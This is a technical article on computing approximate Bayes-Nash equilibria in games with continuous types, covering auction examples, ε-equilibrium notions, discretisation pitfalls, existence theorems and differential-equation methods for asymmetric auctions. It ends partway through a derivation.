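# Computing Bayes-Nash equilibria when types are continuous: numerical methods and how far to trust them

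## What is being searched for

In a Bayesian game, each player has private information and only a probability distribution for what the others know. The standard example is a sealed-bid auction, in which each bidder must choose a bid knowing what the item is worth to them but not what it is worth to their rivals. Other examples are firms that set prices without knowing each other's costs, and a buyer and a seller who bargain without knowing each other's limits.

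The usual prediction for such a game is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, which gives each player a plan such that nobody can expect to do better by changing only their own. Auction designers use these equilibria to compare rules before adopting them, and bidders can use them to plan. Economists have worked out the equilibrium on paper for a few games. The rest need a computer, which can usually only approximate the equilibrium when private information varies continuously.

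### Types, prior, strategies

The model comes from John Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III. Part I* (1967), which starts from a problem about two firms competing on price. Firm 1's price depends on what it expects firm 2's costs to be, on what it thinks firm 2 expects firm 1's costs to be, on what it thinks firm 2 thinks about that, and so on without end. Harsanyi avoided this regress by starting the game with a lottery that draws a *type* for each player, meaning everything that player privately knows. All players know the lottery's probabilities, called the *prior*, but each sees only their own type. This turns ignorance about the game into ignorance about a past random event, which game theorists could already analyze.

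This works only if each player's beliefs about the others come from conditioning one joint distribution on that player's own type. Harsanyi showed in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* that such a distribution is essentially unique if it exists. Most of the computational literature assumes a prior that everyone knows.

In symbols, player $i$ has a type $v_i$, picks an action $b_i$, and receives a payoff $u_i(v_i, b_1, \dots, b_n)$ that depends on everybody's actions. (In some games it also depends on the others' types, as when rival bidders hold different estimates of the same oil field.) A *strategy* $\beta_i$ is a function that gives an action $\beta_i(v_i)$ for every type the player might have. Write $\beta_{-i}$ for the strategies of everyone except $i$. The expected payoff of type $v_i$ from action $b_i$ is then

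$$\bar u_i(v_i, b_i, \beta_{-i}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,u_i(v_i, b_i, \beta_{-i}(v_{-i})) \,\big|\, v_i\,\big],$$

where the average runs over the other players' types, given one's own. The strategies form a Bayes-Nash equilibrium if, for every player and almost every type, $\beta_i(v_i)$ gives at least as high an expected payoff as any other action. "Almost every" allows exceptions whose total probability is zero.

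We can also think of a player as choosing the whole function $\beta_i$ before learning their type, to maximise the payoff averaged over all types. Harsanyi showed that this is equivalent to maximising the payoff of each type separately, again except on a set of types with probability zero. The equivalence no longer holds when the equilibrium is only approximate.

### A first-price auction with two bidders

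Two bidders want one item. Their values for it are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each submits a sealed bid, and the higher bidder wins and pays that bid. A winner with value $v$ and bid $b$ gains $v-b$, the loser gains nothing, and a coin toss settles ties. Bidding one's full value always yields a gain of zero, so a bidder must bid less to profit, which lowers the chance of winning.

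Suppose bidder 2 follows a strategy $\beta$ that rises smoothly with value from $\beta(0)=0$. Bidder 1, with value $v$, bids $b$ and wins when bidder 2's value lies below $\beta^{-1}(b)$. Values are uniform on $[0,1]$, so the probability of this is $\beta^{-1}(b)$ itself, and bidder 1 expects

$$(v-b)\,\beta^{-1}(b).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives the first-order condition

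$$\frac{v-b}{\beta'(\beta^{-1}(b))} = \beta^{-1}(b).$$

On the left is the gain from winning slightly more often, on the right the cost of paying slightly more on every win. Now look for an equilibrium in which both bidders use the same $\beta$. The best bid at value $v$ must then be $\beta(v)$, so $\beta^{-1}(b)=v$ and the condition turns into

$$v\,\beta'(v) + \beta(v) = v.$$

The left side is the derivative of $v\beta(v)$. Integrating gives $v\beta(v) = v^2/2$, with no constant because $v\beta(v)$ is zero at $v=0$. So $\beta(v)=v/2$, meaning each bidder bids half their value.

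A first-order condition only produces candidates, so this one needs checking. Against a rival who bids half their value, a bid $b$ of at most 1/2 wins with probability $2b$. The expected payoff $2b(v-b)$ is a parabola that peaks at $b=v/2$, where it equals $v^2/2$. Bidding above 1/2 never helps, because a bid of exactly 1/2 already wins for certain at a lower price. So a bidder with value 0.8 bids 0.4, wins with probability 0.8 and has an expected payoff of 0.32.

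William Vickrey solved the uniform case in 1961, and the method carries over to any number of bidders who draw their values independently from one distribution $F$. Let $G(t)=F(t)^{n-1}$ be the probability that all $n-1$ rivals have values below $t$. The same steps lead to $\frac{d}{dv}[G(v)\beta(v)] = v\,G'(v)$, and hence to

$$\beta(v) = \frac{1}{G(v)}\int_{\underline v}^{v} t\,G'(t)\,dt \;=\; v - \int_{\underline v}^{v} \frac{F(t)^{n-1}}{F(v)^{n-1}}\,dt,$$

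where $\underline v$ is the lowest possible value. The middle expression is the expected highest rival value, given that it lies below one's own. In other words, bidders assume that they have the highest value and bid what they then expect the runner-up's value to be. The form on the right is the one used by Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions*, who trace it to work by Riley and Samuelson and by Milgrom and Weber in the early 1980s. With $n$ bidders and uniform values it gives $\frac{n-1}{n}v$, so ten bidders would each bid 90% of their value.

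### Where the formulas stop

When a player has finitely many types, a strategy is a list of numbers, one action for each type, which a computer can store and adjust. When the type can be any number between 0 and 1, a strategy is a function, and no finite list of numbers can describe every possible function. *Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions* (Heidekrüger, Sutterer and colleagues, 2021) notes that the space of strategies is infinite-dimensional unless the types are finite.

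The difficulty is easier to see if each type is treated as a separate player, as Reinhard Selten suggested to Harsanyi. Each player chooses an action before the lottery decides which types take part. Two bidders with ten types each then become twenty players. With continuous types, each bidder becomes infinitely many players, and the best action for any one of them depends on what all of the other bidder's types do.

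The derivation of $v/2$ got around this because symmetry left one unknown function, which had to satisfy one linear differential equation. Few models are this simple. If two bidders draw their values from different distributions, there are two unknown functions and a system of non-linear differential equations, which has no closed-form solution for general distributions. *On the Convergence of Learning Algorithms in Bayesian Auction Games* (Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues, 2023) lists other changes that usually leave no explicit formula: values that depend on one another, several items for sale, and bidders who care about something other than expected profit, such as avoiding risk.

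In combinatorial auctions, where people bid on bundles of items, the known solutions cover small cases. The most studied of these has two items and three bidders, two of whom want one item each while the third wants both. Even the symmetric single-item auction has no general formula if bids must be whole cents.

So for most games there is no formula to evaluate, and for many of them nobody has proved that an exact equilibrium exists.

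### Approximate equilibrium

The way out is to ask for a little less. The *utility loss* of type $v_i$ from playing $b_i$ is the amount it could still gain by switching to its best action while the others keep their strategies:

$$\ell_i(v_i, b_i, \beta_{-i}) = \sup_{b'}\, \bar u_i(v_i, b', \beta_{-i}) - \bar u_i(v_i, b_i, \beta_{-i}).$$

The formula uses a supremum, or least upper bound, because there may be no best action. Against a rival who is sure to bid 0.3, a bidder wants to bid as little above 0.3 as possible, but there is no lowest bid above 0.3. Pieroth and Sandholm (2024), in *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions*, use utility loss to define two kinds of ε-equilibrium. In the *interim* version, no type of any player has a utility loss above ε. In the *ex ante* version, no player's loss exceeds ε on average over that player's own types.

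In the two-bidder auction, if both bidders bid their full value, each earns nothing. Against a rival who does this, a bid of $b$ wins with probability $b$, so the best reply is $v/2$, which earns $v^2/4$. The loss from bidding full value is therefore $v^2/4$, which peaks at 0.25 when $v=1$ and averages 1/12, or about 0.083, over all values. This makes bidding full value an interim ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.25 and an ex ante one with ε of about 0.083. If both bidders instead bid half their value, ε = 0 in both senses.

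Any other pair of strategies in this auction also has some ε, because payoffs are bounded. *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification* (Bosshard, Bünz and colleagues, 2018) bases its approach on this observation. Looking for strategies with as small an ε as possible is a well-defined task even in a game that may have no exact equilibrium.

An interim ε-equilibrium is always an ex ante one with the same ε, but an ex ante ε-equilibrium can have a much larger interim ε. Suppose bidder 2 bids half their value, and bidder 1 does the same except at values above 0.99, where bidder 1 bids zero. At value 1, bidder 1 gives up an expected payoff of 0.5. Values above 0.99 occur only one time in a hundred, so bidder 1's average loss is just under 0.005. Bidder 2's best reply hardly changes, and bidder 2 loses at most 0.005 at any value. The pair is therefore an ex ante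 ε-equilibrium with ε of about 0.005, some 3% of the 1/6 that a bidder expects on average in the exact equilibrium, but its interim ε is 0.5, about a hundred times larger.

If the ex ante loss is ε, types that lose δ or more have prior probability at most ε/δ, and the example comes close to that limit. When ε = 0, we recover Harsanyi's result that almost every type loses nothing, because a quantity that is never negative and averages zero must be zero almost everywhere.

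The choice of version depends on the use. Heidekrüger and colleagues chose the ex ante version, which gives rare types little weight, while Bosshard and colleagues chose the interim one, which treats every type equally. A reader comparing published values of ε has to know which version each paper uses, and the terminology is not always consistent. An appendix to *On the Computation of Equilibria in Discrete First-Price Auctions* (2024) notes that an earlier paper by Chen and Peng used "well-supported" for the interim version, although complexity theorists usually use that term for a condition on randomised strategies.

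ε is an amount of payoff, so an ε of 0.005 matters much more when values run from 0 to 1 than when they run to a million. It doesn't measure the distance between strategies. Against a rival who bids $v/2$, a bid 0.05 away from the best one lowers the expected payoff by only 0.005.

The practical aim is a small, reliable ε. Making it reliable is harder than making it small, because computing ε exactly requires averaging over all the rivals' types and searching over every possible action, and in most games a program can do neither exactly. If the program misses the best deviation, it will report an ε that is too low.

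### What a program makes finite

Every method has to replace something infinite with something finite. The infinite object can be the types, the actions, or the family of strategies the program searches, and replacing any of them changes the game.

A program can replace the uniform prior over types with a hundred equally likely values. Each strategy then becomes a list of bids, but the incentives change. A rival with a fixed bid for each of a hundred values has at most a hundred possible bids, so a bidder's chance of winning jumps at each of those bids and stays flat in between. This gives the bidder an incentive to bid just above one of the rival's bids, which would not exist if the rival's bids were spread smoothly.

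With finitely many actions and continuous types, a strategy in which bidders with higher values never bid less is a step function, fully described by the types at which the bid rises. Bidders across a whole range of types make the same bid, so ties happen regularly, whereas they have probability zero in the original game's equilibrium. The discrete version is sometimes more realistic because money comes in increments, and Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues treat continuous bids as a convenient abstraction.

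The third option leaves types and actions continuous and restricts the shape of strategies, for instance to piecewise-linear functions, or to neural networks with a fixed number of parameters, as Heidekrüger and colleagues do. How much accuracy this loses depends on whether the restricted family contains the equilibrium. For example, a program that considers only bids that are a fixed multiple of value can find the exact equilibrium when values are uniform on $[0,1]$, because the equilibrium bid is $v/2$. When values are uniform on $[1,2]$, it cannot, because the symmetric formula gives $(1+v)/2$, which is not a fixed multiple of $v$.

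A program that works in the changed game normally compares each strategy only with the alternatives it has kept, so it can report a small ε that doesn't hold in the original game. Bosshard and colleagues call this the false precision problem and illustrate it with an extreme case, adapted here to the two-bidder auction. If the only bid allowed is zero, both bidders bid zero, a coin toss picks the winner, and the program correctly reports ε = 0 for that game because no other action is available. In the original game, a bidder with value 1 expects 0.5 from bidding zero but could get almost 1 by bidding a cent, so the true interim ε is 0.5.

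A program can make both types and actions finite, as Bichler, Fichtl and Oberlechner (2023) do in *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games*. For single-item auctions, they prove that an approximate equilibrium of the discretised game also approximates an equilibrium of the original game, if the original has one. This condition matters because some auctions have an equilibrium when discretised but none when continuous.

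## Checking that there is an equilibrium to find, and how many

Every strategy profile is an ε-equilibrium for some ε, so a program that looks for an approximate equilibrium can return an answer even when the game has no exact one. In such a game, ε may have a positive lower bound, and a search that stalls there looks the same as one with a bug or too little computing time. An existence theorem rules out the lack of an equilibrium as the cause, and several such theorems also narrow down the strategies a program needs to search.

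### Continuous payoffs

Harsanyi's existence proof covers games with finitely many types and actions. For continuous types, the standard result is in Milgrom and Weber's *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information* (1985). A *distributional strategy* is a joint probability distribution over a player's types and actions whose marginal over types is the prior. For example, the strategy of bidding half one's value, $b=v/2$, becomes a distribution with all its probability on that line. If a type tosses a coin between two actions, its probability is split equally between them.

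This representation helps because an existence proof requires sequences of strategies to have limits that are also strategies. Suppose a player whose type lies between 0 and 1 alternates between left and right on successive thousandths of the types, and consider a sequence of such strategies with thinner and thinner slices. Hardly any type's action settles down, so these functions have no limit. The corresponding distributions do converge, to the distribution for a player who tosses a fair coin at every type.

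Milgrom and Weber's existence result requires payoffs that are continuous in the actions, and *absolute continuity of information*. Kojevnikov and Song (2026) define the second condition in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*. The prior must give probability zero to every event that would have probability zero if the players drew their types independently, each from their own marginal distribution. The condition fails if two players see the same continuous signal, because their types are then certain to be equal, an event that has probability zero under independent draws.

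A matching game shows why this matters. Two players each get 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. If both see the same signal and use the alternating strategies above, they match every time, however thin the slices. In the limit, each tosses a separate coin and they match half the time, so the payoff jumps and the proof fails. A little independent noise in each player's signal removes the jump, because the players match only about half the time once the slices are much thinner than the noise. *Existence of Equilibrium in Auctions and Discontinuous Bayesian Games* (Jackson and Swinkels, 1999 draft) distinguishes in the same way between perfectly correlated types, which violate the condition, and types spread over an arbitrarily narrow band around equality, which satisfy it.

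A model passes this test if its types have an ordinary joint density or if there are only countably many types. If payoffs are also continuous, the game has an equilibrium. Balder's *Generalized Equilibrium Results for Games with Incomplete Information* (1988) improved the result and restated it for behavioural strategies, which assign each type a probability distribution over actions. Kojevnikov and Song extend it to players who do not share a prior.

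However, the equilibrium may require players to randomise. Athey's *Single Crossing Properties and the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games* (2001) describes an example by Radner and Rosenthal in which two players each choose one of two actions, and player 2 pays player 1 a dollar if the choices match. Their types are uniform on the triangle $0\le t_1\le t_2\le 1$ and do not affect payoffs. It is an equilibrium for both to toss fair coins, but there is no equilibrium in which each type has one definite action. Strategies that switch rapidly between actions as the type changes come close to the coin tosses, but no smooth or monotone strategy does. A program that searches only smooth functions from types to actions would therefore fail here.

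### Single crossing

Auctions violate the continuity requirement, because raising a bid slightly above a rival's turns a loss into a win. Athey's theorem deals with this by using the order of the types. Payoffs have the *single crossing* property if, for any two actions, whenever some type prefers the higher one, every higher type does too. Athey requires this only when all the other players use monotone strategies.

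In the first-price auction, let $P(b)$ be the probability that a bid of $b$ wins. A bidder with value $v$ who raises the bid from $b_L$ to $b_H$ gains

$$(v-b_H)P(b_H)-(v-b_L)P(b_L) = v\,[P(b_H)-P(b_L)] - [\,b_HP(b_H)-b_LP(b_L)\,].$$

This is a straight line in $v$. Its slope is never negative, since a higher bid wins at least as often, so the line can cross zero only once, from below. For example, if the rival bids half their value, a bid of 0.3 wins with probability 0.6 and a bid of 0.4 wins with probability 0.8. The gain from the higher bid is $0.2v-0.14$, so bidders with values above 0.7 prefer 0.4 and those below prefer 0.3. The argument holds for any rival strategy because the bidders' values are independent. If values are correlated, $P$ also depends on $v$ and the condition is harder to check.

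Athey first proves existence when there are finitely many actions, so that a monotone strategy is a list of *jump points*, the types at which the action rises. Single crossing ensures that some best response to monotone strategies is itself monotone. It also ensures that averaging two optimal lists of jump points gives another optimal list, as Kakutani's fixed-point theorem requires. Athey then makes the grid of actions finer. The equilibrium strategies are bounded monotone functions, so a subsequence of them converges, and if payoffs are continuous the limit is an equilibrium of the original game.

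For auctions, Athey also has to rule out ties in the limit. If two bidders placed the same bid over a range of types, then on a fine enough grid one of them could bid slightly more and beat nearly all of the other's types in that range while paying almost nothing extra. Such ties therefore cannot arise in a limit of equilibria. The theorem covers first-price auctions in which bidders differ in their value distributions, attitudes to risk (within limits) and reserve prices. It also covers firms that compete on price with privately known costs.

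The theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium in monotone strategies, so a program can ignore all other strategies. It also ensures that, if the rivals play monotone strategies, comparing a player's strategy only with other monotone ones gives the true utility loss, so this restriction doesn't cause the false precision problem. Athey also shows that a subsequence of the equilibria on finer and finer grids converges to an equilibrium of the original game, but if that game has several equilibria, the whole sequence may jump between them.

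Athey's list of auctions does not cover those with more than two dissimilar bidders whose values depend on each other's information and whose types are *affiliated*, which roughly means that high types tend to occur together. Reny and Zamir (2004) give conditions under which such first-price auctions have a monotone equilibrium. They point out that analysing bids through first-order conditions is "vacuous" if no equilibrium exists.

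Reny (2011), in *On the Existence of Monotone Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games*, generalised Athey's approach by weakening its requirement that the set of monotone best responses be convex. The set need only be able to shrink continuously to a single point within itself, as a plus sign can, though it isn't convex. This is easy to show because a player with two best responses can use one for low types and the other for high types, and move from the first to the second by sliding the cut-off. The proof works for types and actions with several dimensions and does not need absolute continuity of information.

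Reny's result also lets the modeller choose how to order the types. In one auction of several identical units to risk-averse bidders, McAdams found no monotone equilibrium under the usual ordering, in which a type is higher only if it has a higher value for every unit. Reny proves that auctions of this kind do have a monotone equilibrium under a different ordering. A program that enforces monotonicity under the wrong ordering could therefore exclude every equilibrium.

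### Auctions without single crossing

Private values can guarantee an equilibrium even when single crossing fails. Jackson and Swinkels (2005), in *Existence of Equilibrium in Single and Double Private Value Auctions*, prove that a wide class of auctions has an equilibrium in distributional strategies if each bidder's value depends only on their own type. Values can be correlated, bidders can want several units, and sellers can submit prices too, as in a double auction. The rule for breaking ties doesn't affect the set of equilibria, so a programmer can pick whichever rule is easiest to code. However, the theorem doesn't rule out non-monotone strategies or randomized bids, so the program may have to search a larger family of strategies.

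Govindan and Wilson's *Existence of Equilibria in Private-Value Auctions* proves that a first-price auction of a single item has an equilibrium, assuming only that the joint density of values is positive and continuous on a hypercube. The proof starts from a modified auction in which everyone who ties for the highest bid wins a copy of the item.

*Non-Existence of Equilibrium in Vickrey, Second-Price, and English Auctions* (Jackson, 2005) gives an example in which bidders have private information both about their own taste for the item and about a quality that matters to everyone. An equilibrium exists if only one of the two affects bidders' values, but can fail to exist if both do.

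### When only the discretised game has an equilibrium

Jackson and Swinkels work through an example of this kind in their 1999 draft, given here with rounder numbers. Two bidders compete in a second-price auction, where the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid, and a coin toss breaks ties. Each bidder values the item at a private part, 0 or 1, plus a common part, 0 or 10, with the two values of each part equally likely. Each bidder has a 2% chance of being unsure, which means knowing nothing about the common part, and otherwise knows both parts. For simplicity, an unsure bidder's private part is always 0.

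In a second-price auction, bidders who know their value can do no better than bid it, so the sure bidders bid 0, 1, 10 or 11. An unsure bidder who beats a bid of 1 has beaten someone who knows that the common part is 0, and pays 1 for something worthless. This happens often enough that unsure bidders should stay below 1. If both bidders are unsure, the item is worth 5 on average, so each wants to outbid the other while staying below 1. As there is no highest bid below 1, this has no solution. (The auction does have a degenerate equilibrium, in which one bidder always bids more than the item could be worth and the other always bids zero. Jackson and Swinkels exclude it because it relies on bids that no sensible bidder would choose.)

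If bids must be whole cents, the problem disappears. Unsure bidders bid 0.99 and tie with each other. Raising a bid to 1.00 would win those ties, which is worth about 0.04 on average, but it would also lead to coin tosses against the sure bidders who bid 1, which would cost about 0.12. A program that solves the game in cents therefore correctly reports ε = 0.

In the original game, an unsure bidder could bid 0.995 and gain that 0.04 at no cost. With bids in thousandths of a cent, the equilibrium bid moves closer to 1, but bidding slightly more still gains about 0.04. So the interim ε in the original game doesn't fall to zero as the grid gets finer. The ex ante ε averages over types, and few bidders are unsure, so it is only about 0.0008 and could easily hide the problem.

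Replacing the coin toss with another tie-breaking rule does not always help, because in some games no tie-breaking rule allows an equilibrium, as Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2002) show in *Communication and Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games of Incomplete Information*. An equilibrium does exist if the players can also send messages about their private information. In the example, tied bidders would announce whether they are sure, and a sure bidder would win against an unsure one, which reproduces what happens on a fine grid. *Supplement to Corrigendum to “Communication and Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games”* (Jackson, Simon and colleagues, 2004) corrects a false claim about the first example in the 2002 paper.

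### Equilibria that nobody can write down

In the next group of games, the trouble comes from the players' information, not from ties or missing maxima, because each player has only two actions. A strategy must be *measurable*, which roughly means regular enough for its average payoff to exist. Hellman (2012), in *A Game with No Bayesian Approximate Equilibria*, notes that nobody can construct a non-measurable strategy explicitly, so a program can't output one.

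Robert Simon published the first game without a measurable equilibrium in 2003. It has three players and still has approximate equilibria for every positive ε. Hellman then found a two-player game that lacks even approximate equilibria in the interim sense.

Hellman's game is easiest to follow if we treat each type as a separate player. A type consists of a stage number and an infinite sequence of coin tosses, and it chooses U or D. Its payoff depends on its own choice and that of one other type, the next type, which belongs to the other player, sits at the next stage and has the same sequence without its first toss. If the first toss is heads, U gives 1 if the next type plays U and 0 if it plays D, while D gives 0.3 in either case. If the first toss is tails, U gives 0.7 in either case, while D gives 1 if the next type plays U and 0 if it plays D. So a type does best to copy the next type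 after heads and to do the opposite after tails.

Letting types randomise hardly helps. A type whose first toss is heads is indifferent only if the next type plays U with probability exactly 0.3, and one whose first toss is tails only if that probability is 0.7. Two types that differ only in their first toss face the same next type, so at most one of them can be indifferent. So the share of types that randomise at one stage is at most half the share at the next stage, a quarter of the share two stages on, and so on, and must therefore be zero.

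Almost every type must then play U or D for certain. Its action is that of the type ten stages later, reversed once for every tail in the first ten tosses. Types at that later stage split evenly between U and D, because two types that differ only in their first toss choose opposite actions. So the first ten tosses don't help predict the action, and the same holds for any finite number of tosses. But under any measurable strategy, the action can be predicted almost perfectly from enough of the early tosses. The game therefore has no measurable equilibrium, and Hellman shows that it also has no interim ε-equilibrium when ε is small enough.

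Non-measurable equilibria do exist. The types fall into separate families whose members affect each other only through such chains, and each family has its own equilibrium. Combining these into one strategy requires choosing an equilibrium for each of uncountably many families, and no measurable rule does that.

The difficulty goes away in the ex ante version. The beliefs in Hellman's game imply that each stage is half as likely as the one before. If every type from stage 20 onwards plays U, and each earlier type plays its best response, worked out backwards from stage 19, then only types at stage 20 or later can lose anything. The chance of reaching those stages is below two in a million, so the average loss is below that too. Simon and Tomkowicz (2018), in *A Bayesian Game without ε-equilibria*, compare such a small set of badly playing types to a firewall.

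Simon and Tomkowicz prevent this by making the choice depend on two later types instead of one. Their game starts from an infinite binary tree of coin tosses. One player chooses between two actions, and two others are rewarded for passing on what that player would do at each of the two branches. With actions labelled 0 and 1, the payoffs push the first player towards playing 0 if the sum of the actions at the two branches and the toss at the root is even, and 1 if it is odd. A firewall no longer works. One badly playing type can cut a long chain, but a tree needs a cut on every branch, and about half the nodes of a finite binary tree are in its last layer.

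Simon and Tomkowicz prove that this game has no measurable ex ante ε-equilibrium for any ε up to 1/1000. In such an equilibrium, the parity rule would hold for all but 0.4% of states. The less common action would then have an average share of at least a third even when any finite part of the tree is known, which measurability rules out. Payoffs in the game run up to about 2,000, however, so the theorem excludes only errors below roughly a two-millionth of the largest payoff, which few numerical methods would detect. Simon and Tomkowicz left open whether a two-player Bayesian game can fail in the same way. Levy (2020), in *On games without approximate equilibria*, still described the two-player case as open, for a broader class of games.

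All these games violate absolute continuity of information. Each type is certain that the other players' types lie in a particular set that has prior probability zero. This can't happen in the usual auction model, where values have a joint density.

### Which information structures are safe

Some models that fail that condition are still guaranteed to have an equilibrium. Hellman and Levy, in *Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States*, study games in which each type considers only finitely or countably many states possible. They group states into the families just described, linking two states whenever some player cannot tell them apart. If a measurable set contains exactly one state from each family, every game with this information has a measurable equilibrium, whatever the payoffs. If no such set exists, some choice of beliefs and payoffs gives a game with no measurable equilibrium.

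Suppose an unknown amount $\omega$ can be positive or negative. Player 1 learns $|\omega|$ and player 2 learns $|\omega+1|$. If the amount is 0.3, player 1 cannot rule out −0.3. At −0.3, player 2 could not rule out −1.7, at which player 1 could not rule out 1.7, and so on. Each family of amounts linked in this way has exactly one member between 0 and 1, so the guarantee of an equilibrium applies. Hellman and Levy then add a third player who learns a number but thinks the true amount might be any whole multiple or fraction of it. Any two amounts that differ by a rational number then belong to the same family, no measurable set contains exactly one member of each family, and the guarantee no longer applies.

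Rounding the signals avoids this existence problem. If every player's signal has finite precision, there are only countably many signals, and Milgrom and Weber's theorem applies. No real instrument measures with infinite precision, so the problem arises only in the mathematical limit, but a modeller who assumes exact signals for convenience can still run into it.

*Equilibria Existence in Bayesian Games* (Hellman and Levy, 2021) adds an intermediate class of games, in which repeating a single step forwards and backwards from any member of a family reaches all the others. Rotating a circle by a fixed irrational angle is an example of such a step. With countably many possible states per type, these games have an ex ante ε-equilibrium for every positive ε, but they may have no interim ε-equilibrium. An algorithm that searches for an interim one may therefore be searching for something that does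 not exist.

### Several equilibria in one bargaining game

A game that has an equilibrium may have many. For example, suppose a buyer values an item at $v$ and a seller's cost of giving it up is $c$, where $v$ and $c$ are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$. Each names a price without seeing the other's. If the buyer's price is at least the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices.

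Suppose the seller names $\alpha+\beta c$. If the buyer names $p=\alpha+\beta x$, trade happens when $c\le x$, and the buyer expects

$$\int_0^x\Big(v-\frac{p+\alpha+\beta c}{2}\Big)dc=(v-\alpha)x-\tfrac34\beta x^2.$$

This is largest at $x=\frac{2(v-\alpha)}{3\beta}$, so the buyer names $\frac23v+\frac{\alpha}{3}$. The same calculation for the seller, against a buyer who names $\gamma+\delta v$, gives $\frac23c+\frac{\gamma+\delta}{3}$. The two rules are best responses to each other when $\gamma=\alpha/3$, $\delta=2/3$ and $\alpha=(\gamma+\delta)/3$, which gives $\alpha=1/4$ and $\gamma=1/12$. The buyer then names $\frac23v+\frac1{12}$ and the seller $\frac23c+\frac14$.

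They then trade whenever $v$ exceeds $c$ by at least 1/4. The difference $d=v-c$ has density $1-d$ for positive $d$, so the expected gains from trade are

$$\int_{1/4}^1 d\,(1-d)\,dd=\frac{9}{64}\approx0.141.$$

Trading whenever $v$ exceeds $c$ would yield 1/6, or about 0.167.

Other equilibria use a single price. The buyer names 1/2 if $v\ge1/2$ and 0 otherwise, and the seller names 1/2 if $c\le1/2$ and 1 otherwise. Neither can do better. A buyer who names less than 1/2 loses the trade, one who names a price between 1/2 and 1 pays more for the same trades, and one who names 1 also buys from the expensive sellers at a price of 1. Trade happens a quarter of the time with an average gain of 1/2, so the expected gains are 1/8. The same construction works for any price $x$ between 0 and 1, with expected gains of $x(1-x)/2$. There is also an equilibrium in which the buyer always names 0 and the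 seller always names 1, so they never trade.

All of these have ε = 0 in the original game, interim and ex ante, so no test based on utility loss can tell them apart. The result depends on where the program looks:

- If it searches straight lines with positive slope, the only equilibrium is the first one. Starting from a seller who names the true cost and letting buyer and seller take turns to respond, the seller's intercept goes to 0.222, then 0.247, then 0.2497.
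- If each player has a single jump, from a price that rules out trade to a price $x$ that both share, the program finds a single-price equilibrium. Every $x$ is possible, so the starting point decides which.
- If the only permitted prices are 0, 1/2 and 1, the program can find only trade at 1/2 or no trade at all.

An analyst comparing the midpoint rule with a posted price of 1/2 would conclude from the first search that the midpoint rule yields 12.5% more, and from the last that it yields the same or nothing. Jackson and Swinkels prove that private-value double auctions have at least one equilibrium with trade, though the theorem later needed a correction, *Corrigendum to “Existence of Equilibrium in Single and Double Private Value Actions”*. Even so, a program can still settle on the equilibrium without trade.

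Some games are known to have exactly one equilibrium. Athey reports that Lizzeri and Persico proved this for a general class of two-bidder auctions, including first-price ones, though their approach extends to more bidders only if the bidders are alike. Without such a theorem, a small ε doesn't identify the equilibrium, and anyone who reports a small ε should also state the family of strategies and the starting points used in the search.

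## Solving the first-order conditions as differential equations

When two bidders draw their values from different priors, each bidder's first-order condition involves the other's unknown strategy. Athey's theorem ensures that a monotone equilibrium exists, and the classic way to compute it numerically is to solve the two conditions as a system of differential equations.

### The equations

Let bidder $i$'s value have distribution $F_i$ and density $f_i$. The *inverse bid function* $\phi_i(b)$ gives the value at which bidder $i$ bids $b$. A bid of $b$ beats bidder $j$ whenever $j$'s value lies below $\phi_j(b)$, so with two bidders, bidder $i$ with value $v$ chooses $b$ to maximise

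$$(v-b)\,F_j(\phi_j(b)).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $(v-b)\,f_j(\phi_j(b))\,\phi_j'(b)=F_j(\phi_j(b))$. In equilibrium the type that bids $b$ is $v=\phi_i(b)$, and therefore

$$\phi_j'(b)=\frac{F_j(\phi_j(b))}{f_j(\phi_j(b))}\cdot\frac{1}{\phi_i(b)-b}.$$

Swapping $i$ and $j$ gives the second equation. Each bidder's first-order condition determines the slope of the rival's inverse bid function. If bidder $i$'s profit margin $\phi_i(b)-b$ is small, winning more often is worth little, so the chance of winning must rise steeply with the bid for $b$ to be optimal.

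With $n$ bidders, the winning probability is a product over all rivals. Hubbard and Kirkegaard (2015), in *Asymmetric Auctions with More Than Two Bidders*, take logarithms, add up the conditions of all bidders and subtract bidder $i$'s own, which leads to

$$\phi_i'(b)=\frac{F_i(\phi_i(b))}{f_i(\phi_i(b))}\left[\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\phi_j(b)-b}-\frac{1}{\phi_i(b)-b}\right].$$

A solution to the first-order conditions could in principle minimize some type's payoff instead of maximizing it. Kaplan and Zamir (2007), in *Asymmetric First-Price Auctions with Uniform Distributions*, rule this out for two bidders when both strategies are increasing. Any bid below the one a type's strategy prescribes is optimal for some lower type, so by single crossing the higher type would gain by raising it. Similarly, a type that bids too high would gain by lowering its bid.

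### Conditions at the two ends

Suppose the lowest possible value is zero for both bidders. A bidder with value zero bids zero, so $\phi_1(0)=\phi_2(0)=0$. Both bidders must have the same highest bid $\bar b$, because a bidder whose highest bid exceeded the rival's could lower it and still win for certain. If the highest possible values are $\bar v_1$ and $\bar v_2$, then $\phi_1(\bar b)=\bar v_1$ and $\phi_2(\bar b)=\bar v_2$.

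The priors supply $\bar v_1$ and $\bar v_2$, but the top bid $\bar b$ depends on how hard the bidders compete, so the program has to solve the equations on an interval whose upper end is unknown until they are solved. The lower end is known, but the right-hand sides become zero divided by zero there.

One case with a known answer is useful for testing. Let bidder 1's value be uniform on $[0,1]$ and bidder 2's uniform on $[0,2]$. For a uniform prior that starts at zero, $F/f$ is just the value, so

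$$\phi_1'=\frac{\phi_1}{\phi_2-b},\qquad \phi_2'=\frac{\phi_2}{\phi_1-b}.$$

Multiplying out the fractions and adding the two equations gives $(\phi_1\phi_2)'=\big(b(\phi_1+\phi_2)\big)'$, and hence

$$\phi_1\phi_2=b\,(\phi_1+\phi_2)+c$$

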